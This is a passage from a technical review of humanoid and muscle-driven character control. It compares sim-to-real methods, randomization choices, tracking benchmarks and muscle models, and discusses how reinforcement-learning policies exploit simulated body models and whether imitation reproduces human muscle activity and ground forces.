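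Holosoma-Global was on average 6 centimetres from the reference and lifted its feet by nearly the right amount, but it took 30% more steps, so better position tracking did not make every part of the gait more faithful. With only four clips, small differences between the policies mean little, but the difference in drift is too large to dismiss.

Cao and colleagues then replayed the robot's runs in simulation with the same software. The simulation predicted the body's pose well, but Holosoma-Local drifted much less there than on the robot. This difference in drift, together with SONIC's larger foot errors, suggests that much of the remaining gap between simulation and the robot comes from contact between the feet and the floor.

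### How much to randomize

Researchers disagree about how widely to vary the physics during training. Liao and colleagues vary only friction, the torso's centre of mass and the joints' default angles, and push the robot at random. They criticize earlier work for randomizing so much that the motion became jittery and less faithful. They attribute their own small gap between simulation and the real robot mainly to accurate modelling and careful engineering.

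The joint controllers are an example. Simulated characters often have very stiff PD controllers, which make it easy to match a pose. On a robot, high stiffness amplifies sensor noise and makes impacts harder. Liao and colleagues therefore calculate each joint's settings from the inertia I of its motor and gears:

stiffness = I × (2π × 10)²

damping = 4 × I × (2π × 10)

For an inertia of 0.01 kg·m², this gives a stiffness of about 39 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 2.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian. The policy's output is scaled so that a value of 1 corresponds to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque at the default pose.

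Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, took over most of this setup but came to the opposite conclusion about randomization. They found that varying more quantities made the robot's behaviour more stable. The actual lists are close:

| System | Friction | Centre of mass | Joint offsets | Mass | PD settings | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
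| BeyondMimic | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Seo and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SONIC | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Holosoma-Local | yes | yes | yes | torso and wrists | no | yes |

The dispute is therefore mostly about mass and PD settings, though the ranges matter too. Neither side published a controlled comparison on a robot. Seo and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm, which reuses old experience, so both findings could be right for the policies each side trained.

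SONIC's results suggest that a policy can cope with added mass without having trained for it. When Cao and colleagues put a simulated backpack, cameras and grippers weighing 4.5 kilograms on the G1, SONIC's position error after walking rose by only about 1 centimetre. Varying the centre of mass and pushing the robot during training may prepare a policy for such a load. Training the same policy separately with each list and running each version many times on the same robot would be more conclusive than any of these comparisons.

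### Corrections learned from the robot

A designer can measure how the actual robot differs from the simulation instead of preparing for many possible robots. ASAP, which He, Gao and colleagues published in 2025, learns a correction from recorded runs on the robot. A neural network adjusts the commands in the simulator so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator. Liao and colleagues object that ASAP needs a separate correction for each motion, and that the correction tends to fit only that short motion.

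In *HumanoidNDM* (2026), a neural network replaces the simulator for this last stage of training. The robot first follows the reference with slow, random deviations. These runs train the network to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. The program then calculates how a small change in each command would affect the tracking error several steps later, and adjusts the policy to reduce that error.

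The usual way to explore is to add random noise to every command, which shakes a real robot. The slow deviations shake it much less. During an arm raise, the joint-jitter score was 1.275 with random noise, 0.099 with the slow deviations and 0.076 with no exploration.

The HumanoidNDM team compared the two methods in simulation. They changed the robot after training, then collected 200 runs with the changed robot. The table gives the average position error of the robot's links, on the paper's scale. The last column is for a policy trained with the change from the start.

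| Motion and change | No correction | ASAP | HumanoidNDM | Change included in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, added weight | 5.33 | 4.09 | 3.59 | 3.11 |
| Walking, altered motor stiffness | 4.92 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.74 |
| Arm swing, added weight | 4.52 | 4.15 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Balancing, altered motor stiffness | 5.88 | 2.61 | 3.82 | 2.46 |

Across five motions and three kinds of change, HumanoidNDM reduced position error by 30% and rotation error by 47%. ASAP, a competing method that the HumanoidNDM team ran themselves, reduced these errors by 23% and 27%, though it did better than HumanoidNDM in some cases, such as balancing with altered motors.

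On a physical G1, the team tested only their own method, with three repetitions per motion:

| Motion and added weight | Position error before | Position error after | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged balance, 1.5 kg on each calf | 5.34 | 4.44 | foot in the air for 0 s | 1.9 s |
| Arm swing, 1.5 kg on the left hand | 5.85 | 2.98 | arm reaches 0.98 m | 1.40 m |
| Capping a pen, 0.75 kg on the left hand | 6.96 | 6.82 | gap of 3.5 cm | no gap |

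The pen example shows most clearly that error averaged over the whole body is a poor measure of whether one hand is in the right place. The average error fell by only 2%, but the robot went from missing the cap by 3.5 centimetres to closing it.

Policies trained in simulation with the weight included did about as well on the arm swing and the pen, so knowing what had changed was enough for those two motions. However, they kept the foot in the air for only 0.4 seconds. The learned network should be more useful for changes that are hard to simulate, and the team reports improvements with elastic bands on the wrists, a bucket of water and a damaged motor.

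Training inside a learned network also brings back the risk in Singh's audit, where policies exploited a network's errors or failed because of them. The HumanoidNDM team adjusts the size of the deviations so that the data cover states close to those the policy visits. This should reduce the risk, and the robot trials check this directly. The method assumes that the change stays constant, so it would not suit a load that keeps shifting.

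### What imitation contributes to the transfer

Every tracking policy described here also had penalties, randomization and torque limits, so its success on a robot can't be credited to the recordings alone. Seo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that walking can transfer from simulation to a robot without recordings. They trained G1 and Booster T1 humanoids to follow speed commands with fewer than ten hand-written reward terms and no reference motion, and ran the policies on both robots. The terms encouraged lifted feet, an upright torso, a normal posture and smooth motor commands. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

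Luo and colleagues argue for training on recordings by comparing SONIC with OpenHomie, a walking controller trained on a hand-designed reward. In simulated tests at commanded speeds up to 5 m/s, SONIC stayed upright in 98.5% of runs and OpenHomie in 43%. But OpenHomie's failures came mostly above 2 m/s, and in a separate test at speeds up to 2 m/s, its best version stayed upright 95% of the time. The two systems also differ in network size, data and computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how much of SONIC's advantage comes from imitation.

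*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) kept the tracking reward fixed and changed one other design choice at a time. In simulation, every version completed all 1,024 test motions without falling, but their accuracy differed. Removing the policy's memory of the last ten time steps raised pelvis-orientation error by 50%. Stiffer PD controllers raised it by 8% but lowered joint-angle error by 3%. Someone who compared only joint-angle errors in simulation would therefore choose the stiffer controllers, which Liao and colleagues consider impractical on hardware.

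Cao and colleagues isolated a penalty that affects torque. They first found that during simulated walking, SONIC's peak demand on the ankle motors was 123% of their 35 newton-metre limit (about 43 newton-metres), compared with 98% for Holosoma-Local. The simulator caps the torque, so SONIC gains no unrealistic strength, but with a higher cap the same commands would be a body-model exploit.

In a simpler version of Holosoma-Local, a penalty on target angles near or beyond the joints' limits reduced the demand to 69% but raised the average body error from 32.0 to 38.7 millimetres. A designer who judged policies by tracking error alone would remove this penalty and drive the motors harder.

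Researchers still need to test robots trained without the tracking reward but with the same penalties, motor model and randomization, and then robots trained with the tracking reward but with each of those removed one at a time. Until then, the evidence supports only the modest conclusion that recordings specify a wide range of movements that would be very hard to describe by hand, while the penalties and the motor model keep the commands within what the robot can do.

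### Benchmarks that score more than tracking error

HumanTracker, a benchmark from 2026, scores policies on 2,500 clips by how many they complete, how large their joint errors are and how human the motion looks. A learned model provides the last score, from 0 to 100, and is meant to agree with human judgement. Cao and colleagues ran their own policies and nine others on it. Five of the results show how the scores can diverge:

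| Policy | Clips completed | Joint error | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-GPT | 90.7% | 0.059 rad | 54.2 |
| Holosoma-Local | 90.3% | 0.075 rad | 51.2 |
| SONIC | 89.4% | 0.116 rad | 50.2 |
| HEFT | 88.9% | 0.058 rad | 46.1 |
| Holosoma-SM | 84.9% | 0.058 rad | 40.9 |

SONIC's joint error was twice HEFT's, but its motion scored higher for human-likeness. Holosoma-SM, an experimental version that learns inside a neural model of the robot, tied for the smallest error but had the lowest human-likeness score of these five and completed the fewest clips. The human-likeness score can vary by 3.4 points between versions of the same policy from late in training, so the gap between SONIC and Holosoma-Local is too small to be meaningful. The score is also most trustworthy when no policy is trained to maximize it, since a policy could learn to exploit the score's errors, just as it can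 exploit errors in a style reward.

The benchmark also shows that the policies do poorly at motions on the ground, which an overall success rate can hide. SONIC completed 93.6% of everyday motions but only 19.5% of ground motions, and the best of the other eight released policies completed 32.3% of ground motions. This may be partly due to the training data. Only 149 of the 174,753 clips used for Holosoma-Local show someone getting up.

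Cao and colleagues also had four people operate the robot through a headset and hand controllers, without knowing which policy was running. In one task, the robot had to kneel, pick up a can and put it in a box on a table. A trial failed if the robot stumbled or dropped onto its knee, even if it recovered. Holosoma-Local succeeded in 72.6% of trials. SONIC v1.1 succeeded in 71.3% when it received the operator's body pose directly, but in only 10.5% when it received the pose converted to the robot's joints. In that mode, it requires the next 0.9 seconds of motion as input, which a live operator can't provide.

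Neither HumanTracker's three scores nor the operators' success rate measures how far the feet slide or how hard they strike the floor. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman penalize both during training, but their published comparison covers only positions, angles and speeds. A policy could do well on all these tests and still slide its feet or strike the floor much harder than the recorded person did.

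## Muscle-driven walkers trained without recordings

Most of the simulated humans described so far had motors at their joints, and designers often guessed how strong those motors should be. Another remedy is to replace the motors with simulated muscles and give the character no recorded motion to copy. In *Learning to Run challenge*, Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018) describe a 2017 public competition that tried this. They suspected that earlier humanoids moved unrealistically partly because their motors did not behave like muscle.

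### How a simulated muscle produces force

A simulated muscle receives a command between 0 and 1, called its excitation. The excitation gradually changes the muscle's activation, also between 0 and 1, which determines how hard it pulls. Kidziński and colleagues give the usual formula:

muscle force = maximum force × (activation × length factor × speed factor + passive factor)

The maximum force is the force a muscle produces when it is fully active and held at its best length. In the competition's model, this force ranged from 557 to 9,594 newtons. The length factor is 1 at the best length and falls when the muscle is much shorter or longer. The speed factor falls as the muscle shortens faster. The passive factor is the resistance a stretched muscle produces even when it is not active.

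Suppose a muscle with a maximum force of 5,000 newtons is half active, has a length factor of 0.9 and pulls 5 centimetres from the joint's axis. If its length isn't changing, it produces 5,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2,250 newtons, or a torque of about 112 newton-metres. If it shortens so fast that its speed factor is 0.3, the torque drops to about 34 newton-metres. A simulated motor with a fixed limit of 112 newton-metres could still deliver its full torque at that speed.

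Muscle activation also takes time to change. *Self Model for Embodied Intelligence* (Zuo, He and colleagues, 2023) uses time constants of 10 milliseconds for switching a muscle on and 40 for switching it off, adjusted for its current activation. By the paper's equation, a muscle takes about 33 milliseconds to go from rest to 90% activation, and about 94 to fall from full activation to 10%. The policy that vibrated the robot dog's feet could reverse its joint targets every 33 milliseconds. A fully active muscle switched off for that long would still be about 30% active, so it would resist the opposing muscle and weaken the shaking.

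A tendon connects the muscle to the bone and stretches like a stiff spring. It can store energy when the foot lands and return it at push-off. Because the tendon stretches, the joint's movement alone doesn't determine how fast the muscle shortens.

These properties prevent many body-model exploits, such as the sprinter's use of unlimited hip motors, but only as far as the modeller's numbers are right. They also don't determine which of the possible movements the character will use.

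### The Learning to Run challenge

The competition's runner was a two-dimensional figure with seven rigid parts, nine degrees of freedom and nine muscles on each leg. It ran in OpenSim, a free biomechanics simulator. The controller set the excitation of all 18 muscles every 10 milliseconds for up to 10 seconds, and the attempt ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres. Soft balls fixed to the ground served as obstacles, and the organizers sometimes weakened a muscle that swings the leg forward.

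Each attempt scored

score = distance in metres − 0.0000001 × ligament force added up over time

The ligaments were springs that resisted extreme joint angles, and the penalty was supposed to discourage movements that would injure a person. By mistake, its weight was much lower than the organizers had planned. A runner whose ligaments pulled with a combined 1,000 newtons for the full 10 seconds would lose 0.0000001 × 1,000 × 10 = 0.001 metres, or 1 millimetre, so in practice the score depended only on distance.

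The competition attracted 442 teams. The highest score was 45.97, or about 4.6 m/s, compared with 20.08 for the organizers' sample controller. Kidziński and colleagues then ran the best controllers on flat ground and compared their joint angles with those of 20 people running at 4 m/s. The joints straightened during push-off and bent to lift the leg, as in people. But the hips swung too far in both directions, and the knee was too bent when the foot landed and bent most at about 80% of the way through the stride instead of 65%.

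Some of this may be because the flat body can't swing its leg outwards, so it has to lift the leg higher to clear the ground. Kidziński and colleagues also suggest accounting for energy use in the reward. Their comparison covered joint angles but not forces, so it can't show whether the winners overloaded their joints. The ligament penalty was tiny and would have done little to discourage overloading.

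Some teams lowered OpenSim's accuracy to train faster, which could have led to simulator exploits. But the organizers scored every entry in their own copy of the simulator, where an exploit that depended on the lower accuracy would probably have failed.

### Muscle-like limits for motors

Simulating muscles is slow, so in *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019) kept the motors but gave them limits derived from muscles. They started from an OpenSim model with 92 muscle-tendon units. For a million combinations of joint angles, speeds and proposed torques in one leg, they calculated the closest set of torques that the muscles could produce, then trained a neural network to predict the results. Whenever a policy output impossible torques, the simulator replaced them with the nearest possible ones.

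They first looked for the highest jump and the fastest release from a swinging bar, using direct optimization instead of reinforcement learning:

| Body | Height of the jump | Forward speed at release | Upward speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors limited to 200 newton-metres | 1.60 m | 3.74 m/s | 3.56 m/s |
| Motors with muscle-like limits | 1.26 m | 2.86 m/s | 2.30 m/s |
| Simulated muscles | 1.27 m | 2.87 m/s | 2.39 m/s |

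The jumper with fixed limits folded its knees and ankles much further than a person would, so it could push over a longer distance. In one deeply folded pose its knee produced 163 newton-metres, while the closest possible set of torques allowed the knee only 102. Human legs can't reach 200 newton-metres with the knee folded, but they can in some other poses, which is why the fixed limit looked reasonable. This body-model exploit added about a third of a metre to the jump. The last two rows agree closely, which shows that the network reproduced the muscle model well, but not that a person would jump that high.

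Jiang and colleagues trained walking and running policies with a version of the reward from Yu and colleagues, who had set torque limits by hand. With fixed limits, the walker twisted its body from side to side and moved its ankles rapidly, using unrealistically large torques. With muscle-like limits, it could use only torques a human could produce, but it hopped when they lowered the penalty on effort. At running speed, the character with fixed limits hopped at every effort penalty they tried, while the one with muscle-like limits ran.

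Realistic limits rule out torques that a person couldn't produce, but they don't prevent hopping, because a person can hop. The limits were also incomplete because the model ignored tendon stretch and the delay in muscle activation. Even with the limits, the running policy used realistic torques at the hip and ankle but did not produce the large knee torque that people use just after the foot lands.

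Training with muscles throughout would have taken much longer, because each round took 7.5 minutes with the full muscle model and 30 seconds with motors. Even with a faster approximation of the muscles, the team could not train a muscle-driven character to run.

### Speed minus effort minus pain

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained muscle-driven models to walk with a reward in three parts:

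reward = speed reward − effort cost − pain cost

The speed reward is exp(−(speed − 1.2)²) below 1.2 m/s and 1 at any higher speed, so the walker gains nothing by going faster. The effort cost is

effort = α × sum of cubed activations + w₁ × average squared change in excitation + w₂ × number of muscles more than 15% active

Cubing each activation favours sharing the work among muscles, since one muscle at 50% activation adds 0.125 to the sum, while two at 25% add only 0.031. Counting the active muscles discourages spreading the work too widely, which matters because people use few leg muscles while a leg swings forward. The program also capped every excitation at 0.5.

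"Pain" here means mechanical load that could cause injury:

pain = w₃ × sum of torques at the joint limits + w₄ × ground force above 1.2 times body weight

The published weights are 0.097, 1.579, 0.131 and 0.073. If the formulas are taken literally, a single muscle above 15% would subtract 1.579 points, more than the maximum speed reward. The program therefore probably scales the terms in a way the formulas leave out, so we can't tell from the weights how much each term matters.

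If the weight α is high from the start, the policy learns to use almost no muscle before it learns to walk. Yu and colleagues had solved this problem with helper forces. Schumacher and colleagues instead start α at zero and raise it only while the model walks well.

After each episode, the program updates a running average of the speed reward and compares it with a threshold. If the average has been above the threshold for a while, α rises by a small step, initially 0.0009. If the average is too low, α falls by the same step. When performance has only just recovered, α stays the same and the step shrinks by 10%. With the published settings, a walker that recovers after a long bad spell needs four episodes above the threshold before α starts to rise again, and by then the step has shrunk to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its former size. α therefore rises more slowly for a body that is hard to control,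 without a schedule planned in advance.

### How closely the walkers matched people

Schumacher and colleagues used the same reward for four models. The match in the table is the share of the stride during which each model's average hip, knee and ankle angles fell within the human range. The last column shows how far each model walked on a course of sloping tiles after training only on flat ground.

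| Model | Degrees of freedom | Muscles | Physics engine | Match with human data | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0918 (two-dimensional) | 9 | 18 | Hyfydy | 0.67 | 10.4 m |
| H1622 | 16 | 22 | Hyfydy | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| H2190 | 21 | 90 | Hyfydy | 0.50 | 10.6 m |
| MyoLeg | 20 | 80 | MuJoCo | 0.43 | not tested |

An older controller with hand-designed reflexes matched people about as well on the smallest model, at 0.68, but walked only 2.5 metres on the uneven ground. The larger models moved less naturally. H2190 bent its knees too little, and MyoLeg swayed from side to side. MyoLeg's ground force also lacked the two peaks typical of human walking, one after landing and one at push-off.

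These figures are best-case results, because the team trained each model ten times, saved many versions of each policy and reported the one that matched people most closely. The journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2025), also defines the human range in two ways. The main text uses the standard deviation across people, while the methods section uses the lowest and highest values recorded, which give a wider range that is easier to match.

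No policy tracked a recording, but human data also influenced the reward, because the team chose the four fixed weights by comparing the resulting gaits with average human strides. The match between simulated and human gaits therefore partly reflects that tuning. Still, four weights shared by four bodies contain far less information than a reference motion, which specifies every joint at every moment.

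### Knees locked to spare the muscles

Without the pain penalty, a model could exploit its joint limits. It bent its knees too far backwards and leaned on the limits to keep its legs straight, which took less muscle effort.

A rough calculation shows why bending the knee backwards reduces the effort cost. Suppose one leg supports 700 newtons. If the knee is slightly bent, so that the force passes 5 centimetres behind the joint, the muscles must supply 700 × 0.05 = 35 newton-metres to stop the leg folding. If the knee bends backwards until the force passes 2 centimetres in front of the joint, the joint limit resists the resulting 14 newton-metres and the muscles can relax. The simulator models this limit as a force that pushes the joint back into its normal range, and that force adds nothing to the effort cost because it requires no muscle activation.

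People also rest on straight knees when they stand, but walking on severely over-extended knees would overload the ligaments. This gait exploits the body model, and the effort penalty that was supposed to make the gait natural encouraged it. The w₃ term, which penalizes torque at the joint limits, removed the exploit. The competition's ligament penalty had the same purpose but was far too small to work.

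In MyoLeg, this term does not protect the kneecap's internal joints, which Schumacher and colleagues left out because including them gave poor results. When they tested removing different parts of the reward, the gaits were worst without the pain costs. They also tried saving energy in other ways, by rewarding low metabolic energy or a low cost of transport. Muscle activity was sometimes low, but the movements were less humanlike.

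### Legs struck together to hop

To train the models to run, Schumacher and colleagues set the speed reward equal to the model's speed and removed the effort penalty and the cap on muscle excitation. The models often crossed their legs, knocked them together and hopped.

They stopped this by penalizing contact between body parts:

contact cost = 10 × (contact force, up to 100 newtons) ÷ 100

If the program applies the published formulas without further scaling, a blow of 50 newtons loses 5 points, as much as running at 5 m/s earns. The penalty stops growing above 100 newtons. Schumacher and colleagues count it as a pain cost because a runner whose legs repeatedly struck each other would be injured. They had also tried penalizing contact between limbs during walking, but it did not improve the gait.

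The exploit behind the hopping is less clear. The forces the two legs exert on each other cancel out, so striking them together cannot by itself push the body forward. The legs may have braced each other and worked like a single stronger leg, which would make this a body-model exploit if the blows were too hard for real shins. Or the engine may have added energy at each collision, as it may have done for the walker that hooked its legs together. Rerunning the simulation with shorter time steps and recording the body's energy would help distinguish between these explanations.

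Yu and colleagues' motor-driven humanoid had also hopped when its legs were very strong, and muscles alone don't prevent it.

### Comparing Hyfydy with MuJoCo

The three Hyfydy models moved more like people than the MuJoCo model. Hyfydy is a physics engine built for biomechanics, and the two simulations differ in several ways:

| Feature | Hyfydy | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Tendon | stretches | fixed length |
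| Angle between muscle fibres and tendon | changes as the muscle moves | fixed |
| Contact force | grows with overlap and speed | solved as a constraint |
| Friction | cone | pyramid |
| Foot shape | three spheres | convex mesh |
| Time step | varies to limit error, about 0.14 ms on average for H2190 | fixed at 1 ms |

Schumacher and colleagues suggest that Hyfydy's more detailed muscles and contacts may explain the more natural gaits. This is plausible, since stretchy tendons helped in earlier simulations. But the team did not run the same body in both engines. MyoLeg has ten fewer muscles than H2190, a different muscle layout, movable toes and no joint between the pelvis and the trunk, and any of these differences could affect the gait.

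The choice of body also made a bigger difference than the choice of engine. The matches for H1622 and H2190, which both ran in Hyfydy, differ by 0.23, while those for H2190 and MyoLeg, which ran in different engines, differ by only 0.07. Running H2190 in Hyfydy with stiff tendons, or MyoLeg in MuJoCo with a much shorter step, would be more informative. The journal article discloses that its co-author Thomas Geijtenbeek owns Hyfydy, which is another reason to want a direct comparison.

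### Sprinting without an effort or pain cost

More recent work suggests that the way a policy controls the muscles can matter as much as the costs in its reward. Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, trained the 90-muscle H2190 model to sprint with the reward

reward = exp(forward speed) × exp(−(sideways speed ÷ 0.1)²)

They used human data only to check the results. The policy does not set the excitations directly. It gives each muscle a threshold length, and a simple stretch reflex computes the excitation:

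excitation = 50 × (muscle length − threshold) + 0.1 × stretching speed

The program keeps the result between 0 and 1 and measures lengths relative to the muscle's best length. A muscle stretched 1% beyond its threshold therefore receives an excitation of 0.5. The policy changes the thresholds only about eight times per stride, once whenever a foot lands or lifts off and once between consecutive events. Muscles that stretch together also pull together, so random exploration produces coordinated movements instead of twitches that cancel out.

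The model learned to sprint at up to 4.7 m/s with an even, alternating gait. With the same body and reward, a policy that set the muscle excitations directly took one or two steps, kicked backwards and dived to the ground. With the algorithm that Schumacher and colleagues had used, the model reached about 2.6 m/s, leaning far forward with an uneven gait. These poor gaits were failures to find a better solution, not ways of gaming the reward, although the dive resembles the way some of Sims's creatures fell over for speed. The reward strongly favoured running, and the model earns about 110 points per time step at 4.7 m/s, compared with 13 at 2.6 m/s.

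The muscles, rather than the reward, limited the model's speed. At top speed, the muscles that swing the thigh forward were fully active but shortened so fast that they produced only 26% to 33% of their maximum force. When Lee and colleagues doubled every muscle's maximum shortening speed, the model reached 6.5 m/s. They note that the doubled value may be plausible, but that no measured group of people supports it. An error in this setting could therefore turn a realistic sprint into an exploit of the body model, and no change in the reward would reveal it.

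The model's sprint differed from human running in how far the knees bent. People bend their knees more as they run faster, up to 117 degrees at 4.5 m/s, but the model's knee bend stayed close to the 85 degrees it reached at 2.5 m/s. The team also compared the model's muscle activity with electrical recordings from the muscles of 19 people (electromyography, or EMG). The average correlation was 0.42. It was at least 0.80 for the calf muscles but −0.44 for the muscle at the front of the shin, which was active at the wrong times. These checks did not include torque at the joint limits, where the knee exploit would show up.

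### Plausible joints with implausible ground forces

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion*, found that a walker's joint angles can look right while its feet press on the ground wrongly. They trained an 18-muscle Hyfydy model with a reward for speed and penalties for effort, joint-limit torque and heavy ground contact, similar to those of Schumacher and colleagues. Two of their controllers set every muscle directly. A third began with a fixed set of reflexes that link each muscle's length, speed and force to its excitation, and the policy adjusted four of the reflex settings by up to 50%.

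The scores measure how well the average stride fits within the human range. A score of 100 means the stride's curve stays inside the range throughout, and 0 means its average distance outside the range is at least the range's width.

| Controller and target speed | Joint angles | Vertical ground force |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control, 1.0 m/s | 81.9 | 27.6 |
| Direct control, 1.2 m/s | 75.6 | 21.5 |
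| Direct control with DEP-RL exploration, 1.0 m/s | 58.5 | 0.0 |
| Direct control with DEP-RL exploration, 1.2 m/s | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| Adjusted reflexes, 1.0 m/s | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| Adjusted reflexes, 1.2 m/s | 92.3 | 89.1 |

Schumacher and colleagues had used the DEP-RL exploration method. Here, its walker struck the ground hard early in each step, even though the reward penalized total ground force above 1.2 times body weight. The plain direct controller's gait at 1.0 m/s would have seemed fairly human if judged by joint angles alone.

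The reflexes improved both scores, and the policy's adjustments made the reflexes more robust. When Zhou and colleagues reduced a calf muscle to 83% of its strength without retraining, the walker slowed from 1.2 to 0.95 m/s but stayed up for the full 25 seconds. A walker using the same kind of reflex controller with fixed settings fell after 1.3 seconds. But the reflexes build knowledge of human walking into the controller, so this is no longer a test of a realistic body alone.

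Other researchers went back to recordings. Zuo and colleagues, whose model has 700 muscles, report that a simple reward for forward speed could produce a high score with a very unnatural gait, so they rewarded the model for tracking motion capture instead. *TERRA* (2026) describes a similar shift in the field, from task rewards to imitation of large motion collections. In *KINESIS* (2025), for example, muscle-driven models learned from 1.8 hours of recorded movement.

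## Muscle activity and ground forces when a model copies human motion

A muscle-driven model that copies recorded motion has a realistic body and is rewarded for moving like a person, but even when it does, it may not produce the forces a person would. Animators can ignore the difference, but someone designing a powered leg brace needs to know the actual load on the knee. *ImDy* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that programs that imitate human motion already contain information about the forces behind it. Several later studies checked such programs against measured forces and muscle activity.

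### What a movement leaves open

Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, explain the problem with the equation of motion:

M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

A recording gives the body's positions, and therefore its speeds and accelerations, which determine the left side of the equation. No motor or muscle acts on the pelvis from outside the body, so gravity and the contact forces alone must account for the acceleration of the body as a whole. If a 70-kilogram person stands still, the floor must push up with a total of 687 newtons.

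When only one foot is on the ground, it supplies the whole ground force, but when both are, the movement doesn't determine how they share it. For example, a 70-kilogram person might stand with their feet 30 centimetres apart and their centre of mass halfway between them. The force under each foot acts at a point called the centre of pressure, which can move towards the inner or outer edge of the foot. If it can move 4 centimetres either way, each foot can carry anything from 37% to 63% of the person's weight, or about 252 to 435 newtons, while the body stays still. The feet can also push outwards against the floor with equal force without moving the body, because the two pushes cancel.

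Even with one foot on the ground, a tiny difference in motion can mean a large difference in force. If the centre of mass shakes 1 millimetre above and below its average height 10 times a second, its acceleration peaks at 0.001 × (2π × 10)², or about 3.9 m/s². The force under the foot then rises and falls by about 40% of body weight, while a reward for matching positions hardly changes.

The motion constrains muscle forces even less. If the knee needs a torque of 30 newton-metres to straighten, the muscles at the front of the thigh, pulling 4 centimetres from the joint's axis, can provide it with 750 newtons. They could also pull with 1,500 newtons while the hamstrings, 3 centimetres from the axis, pull back with 1,000. The torque is still 60 − 30 = 30 newton-metres and the leg moves in the same way, but the muscles now pull across the joint with a combined 2,500 newtons.

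To check a simulation, researchers measure ground forces with plates in the floor and muscle activity with electromyography (EMG). They estimate human joint torques by inverse dynamics, which calculates them from the recorded motion and the measured ground forces. Most of the results below are correlations, which equal 1 when two curves have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. Correlation doesn't measure differences in size, so a simulated force that is twice the measured force at every moment still has a correlation of 1.

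### Human joint angles with partly human muscle activity

*KINESIS* trained three MuJoCo models, with 80, 86 and 290 muscles, to follow the positions and speeds of a few points on a recorded body. To discourage opposing muscles from working against each other, the reward subtracted

effort = sum of activations + square root of the sum of squared activations

If one muscle can do a job at 20% activation, the effort is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If it instead works at 50% against an equally strong opposing muscle at 30%, the effort is 0.8 + 0.58 = 1.38. When the policy set muscle activations directly, the models completed 94% to 97% of 108 unfamiliar motions, with an average position error of about 43 millimetres.

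Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, trained a whole-body model with 416 muscles on the same collection of recorded walking, turning and running. Their reward resembled DeepMimic's, with an added penalty on muscle effort. They compared the model's gait with recordings of other people, averaged over nine participants. For walking at 1.2 m/s, the average correlation was 0.90 for joint angles and 0.79 for joint torques; for running, it was 0.81 for joint angles. The ground force in walking had the two peaks typical of people, which Schumacher and colleagues' MyoLeg model had lacked when it learned without recordings.

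Muscle activity matched less well, with EMG correlations of 0.2 to 0.6 for eight muscles of the right leg, compared with roughly 0 to 0.45 for *KINESIS*. These ranges cover different muscles, training runs and reward settings, so the two systems can't be ranked precisely from them. Which system copied motion better also depends on the measure. The 416-muscle model's average position error was 128 millimetres in room coordinates, three times that of the *KINESIS* models, but only 23 millimetres when positions were measured relative to the pelvis.

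Li and colleagues conclude that imitating motion well does not guarantee faithful muscle activity. A perfect match can't be expected, because muscle activity also differs between people. For most muscles, the model did about as well as static optimization, the traditional method of estimating muscle activity from inverse dynamics. In the best cases, its muscle activity matched a person's as closely as another person's would.

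### Better references and stronger muscles

Some of the errors may come from the reference motion. Li and colleagues compared two ways of fitting recorded motion to their model. One attaches massless markers to 17 points on the skeleton and has MuJoCo pull the body into place. The other adapts General Motion Retargeting, which calculates joint angles that stay within the joints' limits.

| Measure | Pulled by markers | Calculated joint angles |
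|---|---|---|
| Frames with a joint beyond its limit | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Clips with a sudden jump in tendon length | 30.1% | 3.2% |
| Joint-angle error after training | 10.7° | 8.0° |
| Motions completed after training | 79.9% | 77.7% |

Jumps in tendon length matter because a muscle's force depends on its length. The success rates differ by less than the variation between runs, so they don't reveal the faulty references. The calculated version took about three times as long per frame, and its advantage was less clear on a collection with martial arts and crawling, where 53% of clips still had tendon jumps. Some of these jumps were probably just fast movements. The comparison covered joint angles and speeds, not muscle activity, so it is unclear whether better references also make muscle activity more like a human's.

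The model could not jump well with muscles of normal strength because its tendons don't stretch. Li and colleagues compensated by making every muscle five times as strong. This resembles a body-model exploit, except that the designers introduced it themselves. They also ended attempts sooner when the body strayed from the recording, much as Ma and colleagues had done. The jump would look human, but its muscle forces would be weak evidence of how people jump.

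### Fifty policies for one walk

In *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much muscle patterns can differ when the motion stays the same. They trained 50 policies to make a model with about 700 muscles copy one man's walk. The man was 1.74 metres tall and weighed 61 kilograms, almost exactly the same as the model, and the recordings included his ground forces and EMG as well as his movement.

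All the policies received a learned tracking reward of the kind used in ADD. Some received only that reward, some also received a penalty on muscle effort, and the rest also received a reward for matching the man's EMG in ten muscle groups.

| Training | Average correlation with EMG | Range across muscles | Correlation with ground forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.479 | 0.006 to 0.897 | 0.853 |
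| Imitation and effort penalty | 0.566 | 0.232 to 0.877 | 0.840 |
| Imitation and EMG reward | 0.973 | 0.907 to 0.995 | 0.833 |

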